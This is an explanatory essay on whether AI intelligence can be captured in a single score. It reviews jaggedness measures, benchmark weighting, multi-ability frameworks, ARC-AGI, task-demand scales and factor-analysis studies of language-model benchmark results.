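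Fable 5.2's remaining gaps were in taste and judgment. While rebuilding Auden's literature course, it wrote confident readings of the poems that took no account of what Auden had said about them, and it identified none of its faults until Mollick pointed them out. Mollick calls the model "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. Bhatia wrote in September 2026, in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, that models can still make basic blunders.

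Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure such changes. For each task, they take the gap between the model's score and the human average, and divide it by the standard deviation of human scores. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the results across tasks, so a model that is equally far above or below people at everything has an index of 0. They illustrate it with two Google models and two tests:

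| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model scores higher on both tests, so it ranks above the older one however the tests are weighted. It also improved more on the test where the older model was weak. But two tests are too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues expect AI to stay jagged.

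Jaggedness is a human-centered idea, since a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth. This limits its value as an argument against the scalar theory. If every AI model had the same uneven profile and each new one was better at everything, all of them would look jagged next to a person, but a single number would still rank them perfectly.

The profiles may not stay so similar. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) treats training as a limited budget that a model's abilities share unequally. On this theory, more training toward a narrow goal won't necessarily make the abilities more equal, though training aimed at a neglected ability can revive it. Developers with different priorities could then produce models that are hard to rank.

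### When the weights hardly matter

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. If the abilities are strongly correlated, the choice of weights for combining them matters much less. In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* that, under common conditions, almost any two ways of weighting the same variables give highly correlated totals.

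Suppose again that there are three abilities, and that scores on each follow a bell curve. Epoch AI's median correlation between AI benchmarks was 0.73. The table shows how many pairs of systems would change places if someone abandoned equal weights:

| New rule | Abilities correlate at 0.73 | Abilities are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Double one weight | 4% of pairs | 11% of pairs |
| Count only one ability | 14% of pairs | 30% of pairs |

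So even a person who ignored two of the three abilities would agree about 86% of the time with someone who weighted all three equally, and most of their disagreements would be over closely matched systems. For today's leading kind of AI, the weights may be arbitrary but make little difference to the broad ranking. But Epoch's figure comes from AI models on existing benchmarks, so it doesn't show how a language model compares with a squirrel or a self-driving car, or how systems compare on abilities that nobody has tested.

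### Rapid progress without a single number

Kelly uses the many dimensions of intelligence as an argument against an intelligence explosion. If there is no single quantity, it may seem that nothing is there to explode. The philosopher David Chalmers had already answered this objection. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates Good's argument using two specific abilities:

- *G* is an ability that amplifies itself: systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more still. Programming might be an example.
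- *H* is an ability people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, that rises whenever *G* rises by enough.

The argument can be made without an overall score. Suppose people can build a system with more *G* than they have themselves, and each generation has *δ* times as much *G* as the one before. After *n* generations, *G* will have grown by a factor of *δ*ⁿ. With gains of 10% per generation, *G* would be more than 100 times as high after 49 generations, and *H* would have risen too.

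The argument for an intelligence explosion still needs evidence that the two abilities go together in the machines concerned. Chalmers treats this as an open question, and thinks a rise in *G* is more likely to make a system better at science than to make it happier. Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and Bostrom give too little support for their assumptions about growth. Chalmers considers a case where gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. If they kept halving, *G* would never rise by more than about 21% in total, so there would be no explosion, whether or not intelligence is a single ability.

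### Which claims the argument reaches

The weighting problem defeats the version of the ranking claim that places any two possible minds on one scale. It still allows the partial order and a rough ranking of systems whose abilities rise and fall together.

This argument has less force against the claim that one score predicts another, because that claim is about correlations, which no definition of intelligence can settle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can reasonably object that evidence from people doesn't carry over to machines, but measuring the correlation in machines of the same kind answers that objection.

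When the claim is about usefulness, a buyer can often avoid arbitrary weights because the particular job determines them. A firm that relies on the third ability all day should choose B over A, but a firm that rarely needs it should choose A, so no single number for usefulness can be right for both.

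## Accounts that divide intelligence into several abilities

A list of separate scores might serve every buyer, even if a single number can't. Psychologists and AI researchers have drawn up several such lists, but they disagree about which abilities to include and whether to add the scores together.

### Two theories of human ability

The best-known list comes from the American psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed seven intelligences in *Frames of Mind* (1983): linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic (skill in using the body), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Gardner later added an eighth, for recognizing plants, animals and other things in nature. Gardner looked for several signs that an ability was separate, such as brain damage that destroyed it but left the others intact, or prodigies who excelled at it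 but were otherwise ordinary. The theory has no total score and no standard test. It implies that we can infer little about a person's level in one intelligence from their level in another.

The main criticism is that most of these intelligences are related when measured. In *Beyond g*, Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006) gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight. People who did well on the linguistic tests also tended to do well on the logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal ones, as expected from the positive manifold. Bodily skill was much less related to the rest. Gardner replied that such tests rely too heavily on language and logic. That may be true, but if so, the theory has no measurements of its own.

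The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory keeps both the general factor and the separate abilities. John Carroll, one of the three psychologists it is named after, reanalyzed more than 460 sets of test scores to see which scores clustered together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes the resulting hierarchy as a general factor at the top, 16 broad abilities below it, and over 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include reasoning about new problems, short-term memory, reaction speed and smell. The theory predicts that two memory tests will correlate more closely with each other than with a vocabulary test, although all three will correlate to some extent. A psychologist can therefore report both a total score and scores for separate abilities. Two children with the same total may need different help if one reads poorly and the other works slowly.

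### Ten abilities for machines

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) applied this hierarchy to AI. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. They dropped physical abilities such as touch and movement, and acknowledge that this leaves out Gardner's bodily intelligence. The remaining ten abilities each count for 10% of the total score. The tests are often simple, such as recalling a story after a delay or picking the larger of two numbers.

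| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But the weights do affect GPT-5's total, because it earned 97% of the points available for knowledge, literacy and mathematics and only 27% of those for the three kinds of memory. The total also depends on how the list divides abilities. Long-term memory counts for a fifth of the total because Hendrycks and colleagues split it into storage and retrieval. If they had treated it as one of nine abilities,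 GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this. They warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing each ability's score along with the total. They also say that the total does not directly predict which jobs AI will automate. But multiplying the ten scores together would be too harsh, because GPT-5's total would be zero due to its inability to store memories, even though someone who wants a letter translated doesn't need that ability.

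A machine may not need humanlike abilities to be useful. Developers often make up for a model's missing long-term memory by giving it a huge amount of text at once, such as all the code for a program. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides a weakness, and expect it to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. For a shorter job, though, the user may not care how the model keeps track of the code as long as it does.

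The scores are also out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues give results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, but we can learn little from them about today's leading models.

Two other lists of abilities have no total score. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, published one of them in June 2025. It has nine scales, covering language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotics. Each scale has five levels, with the top level equivalent to human ability. Experts placed the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on all nine. The OECD intends the scales to help governments compare what AI can do with what jobs and schools require.

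In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a list of ten cognitive faculties and a plan to compare models with a representative sample of adults on each. The list treats attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to judge one's own thinking) as separate faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count understanding other minds as part of reasoning. Both lists are sensible, but they would produce different overall scores if the scores on each were averaged with equal weights.

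### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

All three lists for machines mainly check how much ground a system covers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten-ability definition requires breadth across fields but doesn't require success under new conditions. That second requirement is central for the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill and intelligence are different things. Skill is how well a system does a task. Intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Without the technical detail, Chollet's formula for a task that a system has learned to a given standard is

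efficiency = difficulty of generalizing ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Suppose two people with the same background reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 10 hands and the other after 1,000. They are now equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. A chess program that needed millions of practice games to become highly skilled may have little intelligence, because it learned so inefficiently.

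Chollet's account separates intelligence from skill but doesn't divide intelligence into parts. He averages learning efficiency over a range of tasks, so the result is again one number, and someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights.

Chollet also created a test, now called ARC-AGI. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Outside knowledge is of almost no help. Language models did badly for about five years, until OpenAI's o3 did well in late 2024. A harder second version followed in 2025. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 85% on that version by April 2026.

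The third version replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, says the games and real tasks both involve "novelty, ambiguity, planning, and adaptation". GPT-6 Astra has since saturated this version, scoring 99.9%.

Yet GPT-6 Astra also failed Epoch AI's office test. Ordinary office work may require coping with novelty and ambiguity, but being able to do so in a game is evidently not enough. Under Chollet's definition, the test score measures skill, and turning it into a measure of intelligence requires knowing how much practice the model had. A model that had trained on thousands of similar games would deserve less credit for the same 99.9% than one that had seen none, and outsiders seldom know whether a model has had such training.

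### Matching a model's abilities to a task's demands

A profile is more useful if it predicts which tasks a model will fail. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a profile in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. Their central idea is to rate tasks and models on the same scales, to compare what a task demands with what a model can do.

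They use 18 scales:

- Eleven are for mental abilities, such as understanding text, logical reasoning, modeling other people's minds and recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge.
- Five are for knowledge: natural science, social science, formal science (such as mathematics), applied science (such as medicine and law) and everyday life.
- Two are for other sources of difficulty: how unusual the task is, and how long it would take a competent person.

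A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. Zhou and colleagues leave working memory and processing speed off the list because they think such ideas reveal little about machines. Together, these two abilities make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total.

Each scale starts at 0 and currently ends at "5 or above". In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues explain that a question is at level 3 if it takes a group of about 1,000 people to have a 95% chance that at least one will get it right. Each further level makes the group ten times as large. The scale can therefore continue upward as AI improves. Unlike a model's score on Epoch's index, its place on the scale doesn't depend on how other models do.

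Rating thousands of questions by hand would take far too long, so the researchers wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o, which rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Fifteen language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek then answered the questions.

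#### One question, step by step

One of the 16,108 items is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated it 5 for applied science, 4 for natural science, 3 for understanding text, 3 for logical reasoning and 2 for working with quantities. It rated the question 0 for everyday knowledge, spatial reasoning and modeling other minds.

The researchers next measured models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. To find that model's ability in natural science, they kept only the 3,785 questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for natural science. This excluded the medical question because its applied-science demand is higher, but that question counts toward the model's applied-science score. They then fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level. The curve fell to 50% at level 4.3, which is the model's ability in natural science. Repeating this on every scale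 gave a profile of 18 numbers.

A percentage score would be less stable. Llama got 62% of those 3,785 questions right. If the test had contained 500 copies of each of the hardest ones, its percentage would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

Now one can compare the profile with the question. The simplest way uses the same S-shaped curve as Epoch's index, with 18 pairs of numbers in place of one:

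chance of meeting one demand = *σ*(ability − demand)

For natural science, the model's chance of success is *σ*(4.3 − 4), or about 57%. If its ability in applied science were also 4.3, its chance there would be *σ*(4.3 − 5), or about 33%. A lack of medical knowledge would then be the most likely reason for a wrong answer, and a hospital would know to look for a different model with more medical knowledge, since better spatial reasoning would hardly help.

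Zhou and colleagues made better predictions with a small program for each model. Each program learned from its model's past right and wrong answers how the 19 numbers relate to success. Given the numbers for a new question, the program estimates the chance of a correct answer.

#### How good the predictions are

The accuracy figure is how often the method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, with both questions picked at random. Perfect prediction would score 1 and guessing 0.5. Using a model's average benchmark score as the prediction would also score 0.5, because it assigns every question the same chance. The table shows averages for the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

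| Questions to predict | All 19 ratings | One overall difficulty rating | A language model trained to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The small program matched the trained language model on familiar material and beat it on new material. Training it took about four seconds for each of the 15 models, compared with 300 hours for the language model. On familiar tasks, its predicted chances of success differed from the real success rates by about one percentage point on average.

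Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the accuracy as about 88%. The paper reports a score of 0.88 on the measure above for GPT-4o, the most predictable model, but this does not mean that 88% of the predictions were correct.

The column for one difficulty rating matters most for the scalar theory. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, then made predictions from that rating alone. On familiar tasks, the single rating achieved about two-thirds of the full 19-number profile's improvement over guessing. On new benchmarks, it achieved about four-fifths. The profile predicts better, but its advantage is smallest on the least familiar material, where a buyer would most want help.

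Some of the predictive success also has little to do with ability. A program that used only how unusual a question was, how long it took and how easy it was to guess scored 0.74 on familiar tasks, about the same as the difficulty rating. Six well-chosen ratings did nearly as well as 19, with scores of 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74 on the three kinds of material. Predictive success alone is therefore not a strong reason to believe there are exactly 18 abilities.

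The better argument for separate scales is that different changes to a model improve different abilities. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step before answering gained most in logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information, and even small ones improved. They also did better at modeling other people's minds, though only about 300 questions tested this. If size and reasoning training acted on a single quantity, one would expect both to raise all the scores in much the same pattern. (Whether AI scores reflect one underlying factor or several is a separate statistical question.)

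GPT-4o rated questions that it also had to answer, which could have biased the ratings, but using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as the rater instead gave almost the same accuracy. A more serious weakness is the shortage of very hard questions. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, got 84% of all the questions right, and the accuracy of predictions about it fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the set would need many harder questions to find their limits. The questions are also all text and all come from benchmarks. Someone could rate an office assignment on the same scales, but the ratings would omit any requirement that the client never wrote down.

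### Should "generality" replace "intelligence"?

Zhou and colleagues still speak of abilities inside a model, whereas Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want evaluators to stop looking for intelligence and measure only how widely and reliably a model performs. They say tests of intelligence usually rest on three assumptions: a good system handles many kinds of task, a fixed set of tasks can represent them all, and a real inner property called intelligence explains success. They keep only the first, which they call generality.

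They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and gets a robot that can't play polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", and fails because the sports make conflicting demands. The first engineer's approach shows that one can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden quantity. But the story isn't evidence against such a quantity, because the third engineer's failure is invented. Real sports do share some requirements, such as balance and quick reactions.

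Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, each with a certain probability of coming up. Choosing those probabilities raises the same problem as choosing weights.

Their second measure, generality, is high when a model reliably solves tasks up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. Users would value such a model because it is predictable. But a generality score would have to be reported together with the difficulty of the tasks. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores about 32 times as high as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10.

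As evidence against intelligence tests, Dhar and colleagues compare results on ARC-AGI with those on LMArena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The models that did best on ARC-AGI were not always the ones that people preferred. The researchers conclude that a high score on an intelligence test is a poor guide to how well a model works in practice.

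That conclusion depends on whether user preference is a fair test. It is reasonable for a company that sells a chatbot, since customers leave products they dislike. But voters often can't tell which answer is correct. Someone who asks how much tax they owe may prefer a clear, friendly answer to a dry one, even if the friendly one gets the amount wrong. Many everyday questions are also easy enough for both models to answer well, so the vote depends on style. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, and it reached second place. The version the public could download ranked far lower.

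The gap between the two rankings therefore shows that solving grid puzzles and pleasing visitors are different abilities, which counts against the view that one number can predict both. It doesn't show which ranking is the better guide to useful work. Dhar and colleagues also compared models on elementary science questions, on picking out names and other details from text, and on recent programming problems, and again found that no model was reliably best. These tasks are closer to what people use AI for, but they are still test questions. A client who pays for a report will judge it by whether its figures are right and whether it is usable, which neither grid puzzles nor votes between two chat replies measure.

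## Whether one factor explains AI test scores

Dhar and colleagues found that no model was reliably best, while Epoch AI found that models mostly keep the same order from one benchmark to the next. Both can be right, because a strong general pattern can have exceptions. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed after Spearman's work on people, measures how strong the pattern is.

### How the method works

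The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Researchers convert every column to a common scale, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the others. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. Finally, they find the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum is the first principal component, and many studies report its share of the total variation.

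If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, *r*, the first component's share for *K* tests is

share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *K*

If every pair of five tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component explains 60% of the variance. A correlation of 0.9 raises this to 92%. Even if the tests are unrelated, it explains 20%, because each test contributes a fifth of the total variance. Researchers therefore often use parallel analysis. They shuffle each column of scores at random, which destroys any link between the tests, and keep only the components that are larger than shuffled tables usually produce.

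Unlike a first principal component, a general factor covers only the variation common to the tests, so it usually accounts for a somewhat smaller share of the total variation in the same data.

### One factor or three

Two early studies of language models found different numbers of factors behind test scores. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one dominant factor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the difference partly to sets of tests that don't cover all the relevant abilities.

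Ilić and Gignac took their scores in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the 3,862 models there were slight variations of one another, so they removed near-copies until 591 were left. They used 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common sense. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

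That factor was dominant, but it could not fully explain the correlations by itself. When Ilić and Gignac tried a model with a single factor, it scored 0.81 on a fit index where they wanted at least 0.95. They got an acceptable fit after adding a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, as well as links between three pairs of similar tests.

In people, the average correlation between mental tests is only about 0.45 to 0.50. The higher average for language models doesn't show that they have more general minds than people do. People get tired, have bad days and can't answer hundreds of questions per test, so their scores contain more random error. On a scale where 1 means no random error, Ilić and Gignac put tests of people at around 0.75 to 0.80 in practice and their own tests of models at 0.97. Correcting for this would raise the human average to about 0.61 and the models' average to about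 0.75, closing nearly half the gap. The models were also given a narrower range of tests, with no spatial puzzles.

More recent data also support a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed Artificial Analysis scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported keeping only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so a one-factor account implies that any two benchmarks should correlate at about 0.58 or more.

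In 2025 Epoch AI found a smaller share, about half, in the data behind the ECI. These benchmarks were more varied and covered tasks such as understanding videos, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game *Factorio*. The data also had many gaps, which Epoch filled with estimates based on similar models. Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on which tests and models the researchers include.

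### Models released years apart

The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), where the first component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). But these models came out over several years, and that alone can produce a high figure.

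Suppose a company releases three models a year and gives each a mathematics test and a programming test. The table shows the two scores in that order:

| Year | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15, 30 | 25, 15 | 35, 30 |
| 2024 | 40, 55 | 50, 40 | 60, 55 |
| 2025 | 65, 80 | 75, 65 | 85, 80 |

Within any one year, the correlation between mathematics and programming scores is 0, because the models that are best and worst at mathematics do equally well at programming. Across all nine models it is 0.88, because the later models are better at both. The first component accounts for 94% of the variation over the three years but 50% within a single year, the lowest possible share with two tests.

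Epoch AI warns that its median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks is affected by the range of models each benchmark covers. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from others.

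To remove the effect of progress over time, Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each test had risen and subtracted the trend. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the test. The remaining variation still correlated positively for every pair of tests, at 0.71 on average, and the first component still accounted for 77% of it. Progress over time therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't fully explain it.

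### What "fell" in the general factor

The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from comparing models released in different periods. The table shows the first component's share in each period. The four-test version leaves out GPQA Diamond.

| Release dates | Five tests | Four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | not reported | 79% (3 models) |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (7 models) | 92% (8 models) |
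| April to September 2024 | 77% (7 models) | 80% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | not reported | 64% (4 models) |

The general factor accounted for less of the difference between newer models, although the models kept improving. It was still statistically significant among the seven models from mid-2024, and no second component passed parallel analysis in any of the cases Krakauer could test.

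Krakauer attributes the decline to specialization. In 2023 the leading companies were mostly building larger models in the same way, but later some concentrated on programming or step-by-step reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the samples are too small to be certain that there was a decline. With seven models, the margin of error on a single correlation of 0.71 runs from just below zero to 0.95, and averaging ten correlations improves the precision only somewhat. The drop to 64% comes from four models, too few for parallel analysis.

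Part of the decline may also come from comparing a long period with a short one. The period with the 92% figure lasted 13 months, so progress had more time to raise the correlations. Krakauer argues that passing time can't explain the decline because scores hardly have time to rise within six months, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the 13-month period.

Krakauer also looked for specialization beneath the general factor by subtracting the first component from the 19 models' scores and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as evidence of trade-offs, in which gaining one skill weakens another. However, with five similar tests, the subtraction alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. If a teacher subtracts a pupil's average mark from each of five marks, for example, the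 remainders must add up to zero, so low ones have to balance any high ones.

Competition mathematics remained positively correlated with advanced science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This suggests two smaller groups of abilities beneath the general one, as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory.

### What could produce a general factor

Several mechanisms could produce the correlations that a general factor summarizes, and a single underlying ability is only the most obvious one.

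Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its size, measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable values it learns in training. Size on its own would account for about 29% of the variation in scores. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradually beyond 30 billion.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives size a larger role, arguing that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for it. Kearns compared three statistical approaches on scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models:

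- Ordinary factor analysis explains the scores by hidden abilities and ignores size.
- An approach based on scaling laws condenses the scores into a few components and uses them to predict other scores, but it makes no allowance for random error in the tests.
- Kearns's own "structured capabilities" model lets size influence several abilities, which then determine the scores, apart from some random error.

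The third approach fitted the scores better than factor analysis did, on measures that penalize unnecessary complexity, and it did not need a dominant factor. It also predicted results on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach did. This is the best evidence here for choosing a statistical model, but all the tests came from one collection, BIG-Bench Hard. The same model might not do best on tests of office work or images.

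Kearns's result is compatible with the 77% that Krakauer found after removing the time trend. Companies often release large and small models on the same day, so adjusting for release date doesn't remove the effect of size. An effect of size doesn't rule out a general ability either, because size might improve one ability that every test uses or many abilities separately. Kearns got a better fit with several abilities, which favors the second possibility.

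Shared training could also explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Companies train their models on much the same internet text and try to improve on many of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look about the same whether one ability drove them all or developers worked on each skill separately.

The choice of tests can also inflate the factor. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from one collection, MMLU. Their tests of European and US history correlated at 0.97, and their three tests of specialized knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more. With two uncorrelated tests, the first component accounts for 50% of the variance. Adding an exact copy of one test raises that share to 67% without adding any information about the models.

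Psychologists have proposed two further explanations for why people's test scores correlate, and these might also apply to machines. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. If there were 100 unrelated skills and each test used 60 of them, picked at random, two tests would share 36 skills on average and correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, without any general ability. If each test used 73 of the skills, the correlation would match Epoch's median. AI benchmarks could plausibly overlap in this way, since most require a model to understand written instructions and keep track of several steps.

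In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more from history lessons, and knowing some history makes the next book easier. The two abilities end up correlated even if they were unrelated at first. Final test scores can't show whether something similar happens in a model, so researchers would have to test it repeatedly during training.

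Experiments could separate these explanations better than more correlations can. If developers trained a model on one narrow skill, improvement in unrelated skills would favor a general ability, while improvement only in skills that share parts with it would favor Thomson's account.

### How well one number predicts new scores

The prediction claim could be true under any of these explanations, because it requires only that scores on some tests predict scores on others. Krakauer's average correlation of 0.71, after removing the time trend, gives a rough idea of how accurate such predictions are. If scores follow a bell curve, the model that does better for its release date on one test will also do better for its release date on a second test about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

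Some of the misses follow a pattern. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch found a second component of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at taking actions on a computer but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch called the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch treats this as weak evidence that developers have to work on each skill separately.

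Scores for separate fields support the pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that most generations of Claude had done better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their overall ECI would suggest. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the gap in mathematics was no more than one point.

Lee's breakdown from the fall of 2026 shows a similar split, with GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but not in software. Field scores compare a model with other language models, so Astra's higher score in mathematics than in software doesn't mean that mathematics is easier for it than programming.

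ECI scores also need dates because Epoch AI fits them all together, so a new model or test result can change the scores of older models. This may be why Fable 5.1's overall score differed between two Epoch publications. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method that gives better-justified estimates of the uncertainty in each score. Small gaps on other rankings also call for caution. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography* that overall leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise, so it is unclear when a higher rank reflects a real difference in ability.

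Predicting scores on a new kind of test is harder than predicting scores on another test of a familiar kind. Epoch suggests trying an unusual benchmark that could not have been in the models' training data, though outsiders rarely know what that data includes. Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to this by adapting three psychological tests. In the first, a model completes a pattern of shapes or symbols. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the ones it has ruled out. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning.

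Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few for precise figures, and the true correlation for the picture version could easily be moderate. Still, the models generally did worse with images than with text, while people found the picture version easier than the written one. A single score based mostly on written tests might well miss this kind of weakness.

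The evidence suggests that a single number tends to predict a model's average score on new tests fairly well, especially when the models being compared were released years apart or differ greatly in size. It predicts less well how a model will score on a single unfamiliar test, or which of the current leading models will do best in a particular field.

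## What a benchmark score measures and what a point of it is worth

A benchmark can predict scores on other benchmarks and still have a misleading name. A test of "reasoning" might mostly reward knowledge, or skill at multiple-choice questions. Even if a test measures the ability it is named for, a rise from 80% to 90% may represent more or less progress than a rise from 40% to 50%.

### Whether tests measure what their names suggest

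*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that benchmarks of "general" ability claim to cover more than they do, and most later criticism builds on this argument. The paper compares these benchmarks to a museum in a children's book about Grover, the Sesame Street puppet. The museum claims to contain everything in the world, but a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper's main examples are ImageNet, which tests whether a program can recognize objects in photographs, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Researchers treated high scores on these as progress toward general vision or language understanding, but nobody had derived the tasks from a theory of either ability, and the builders had mostly used what was easily available.

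Shared tests became popular in the 1980s for practical jobs such as transcribing speech, where one can check whether the test resembles the job. One can't check a test of "understanding language" this way, because there is no particular job to compare it with.

Part of this argument would count against every exam, because every exam is finite. A driving test covers only a few streets, but it works if those streets are typical of the roads people use. The better criticism is that benchmark makers often don't say what their tasks are supposed to be typical of. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, and object mainly to the claim of generality.

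Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for such faults systematically. They started with 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. After a language model had screened these, 29 experts went through the remaining 522 and kept 445 for a full review. They found that:

- 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
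- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12% took all their questions from whatever data were easiest to get.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability.

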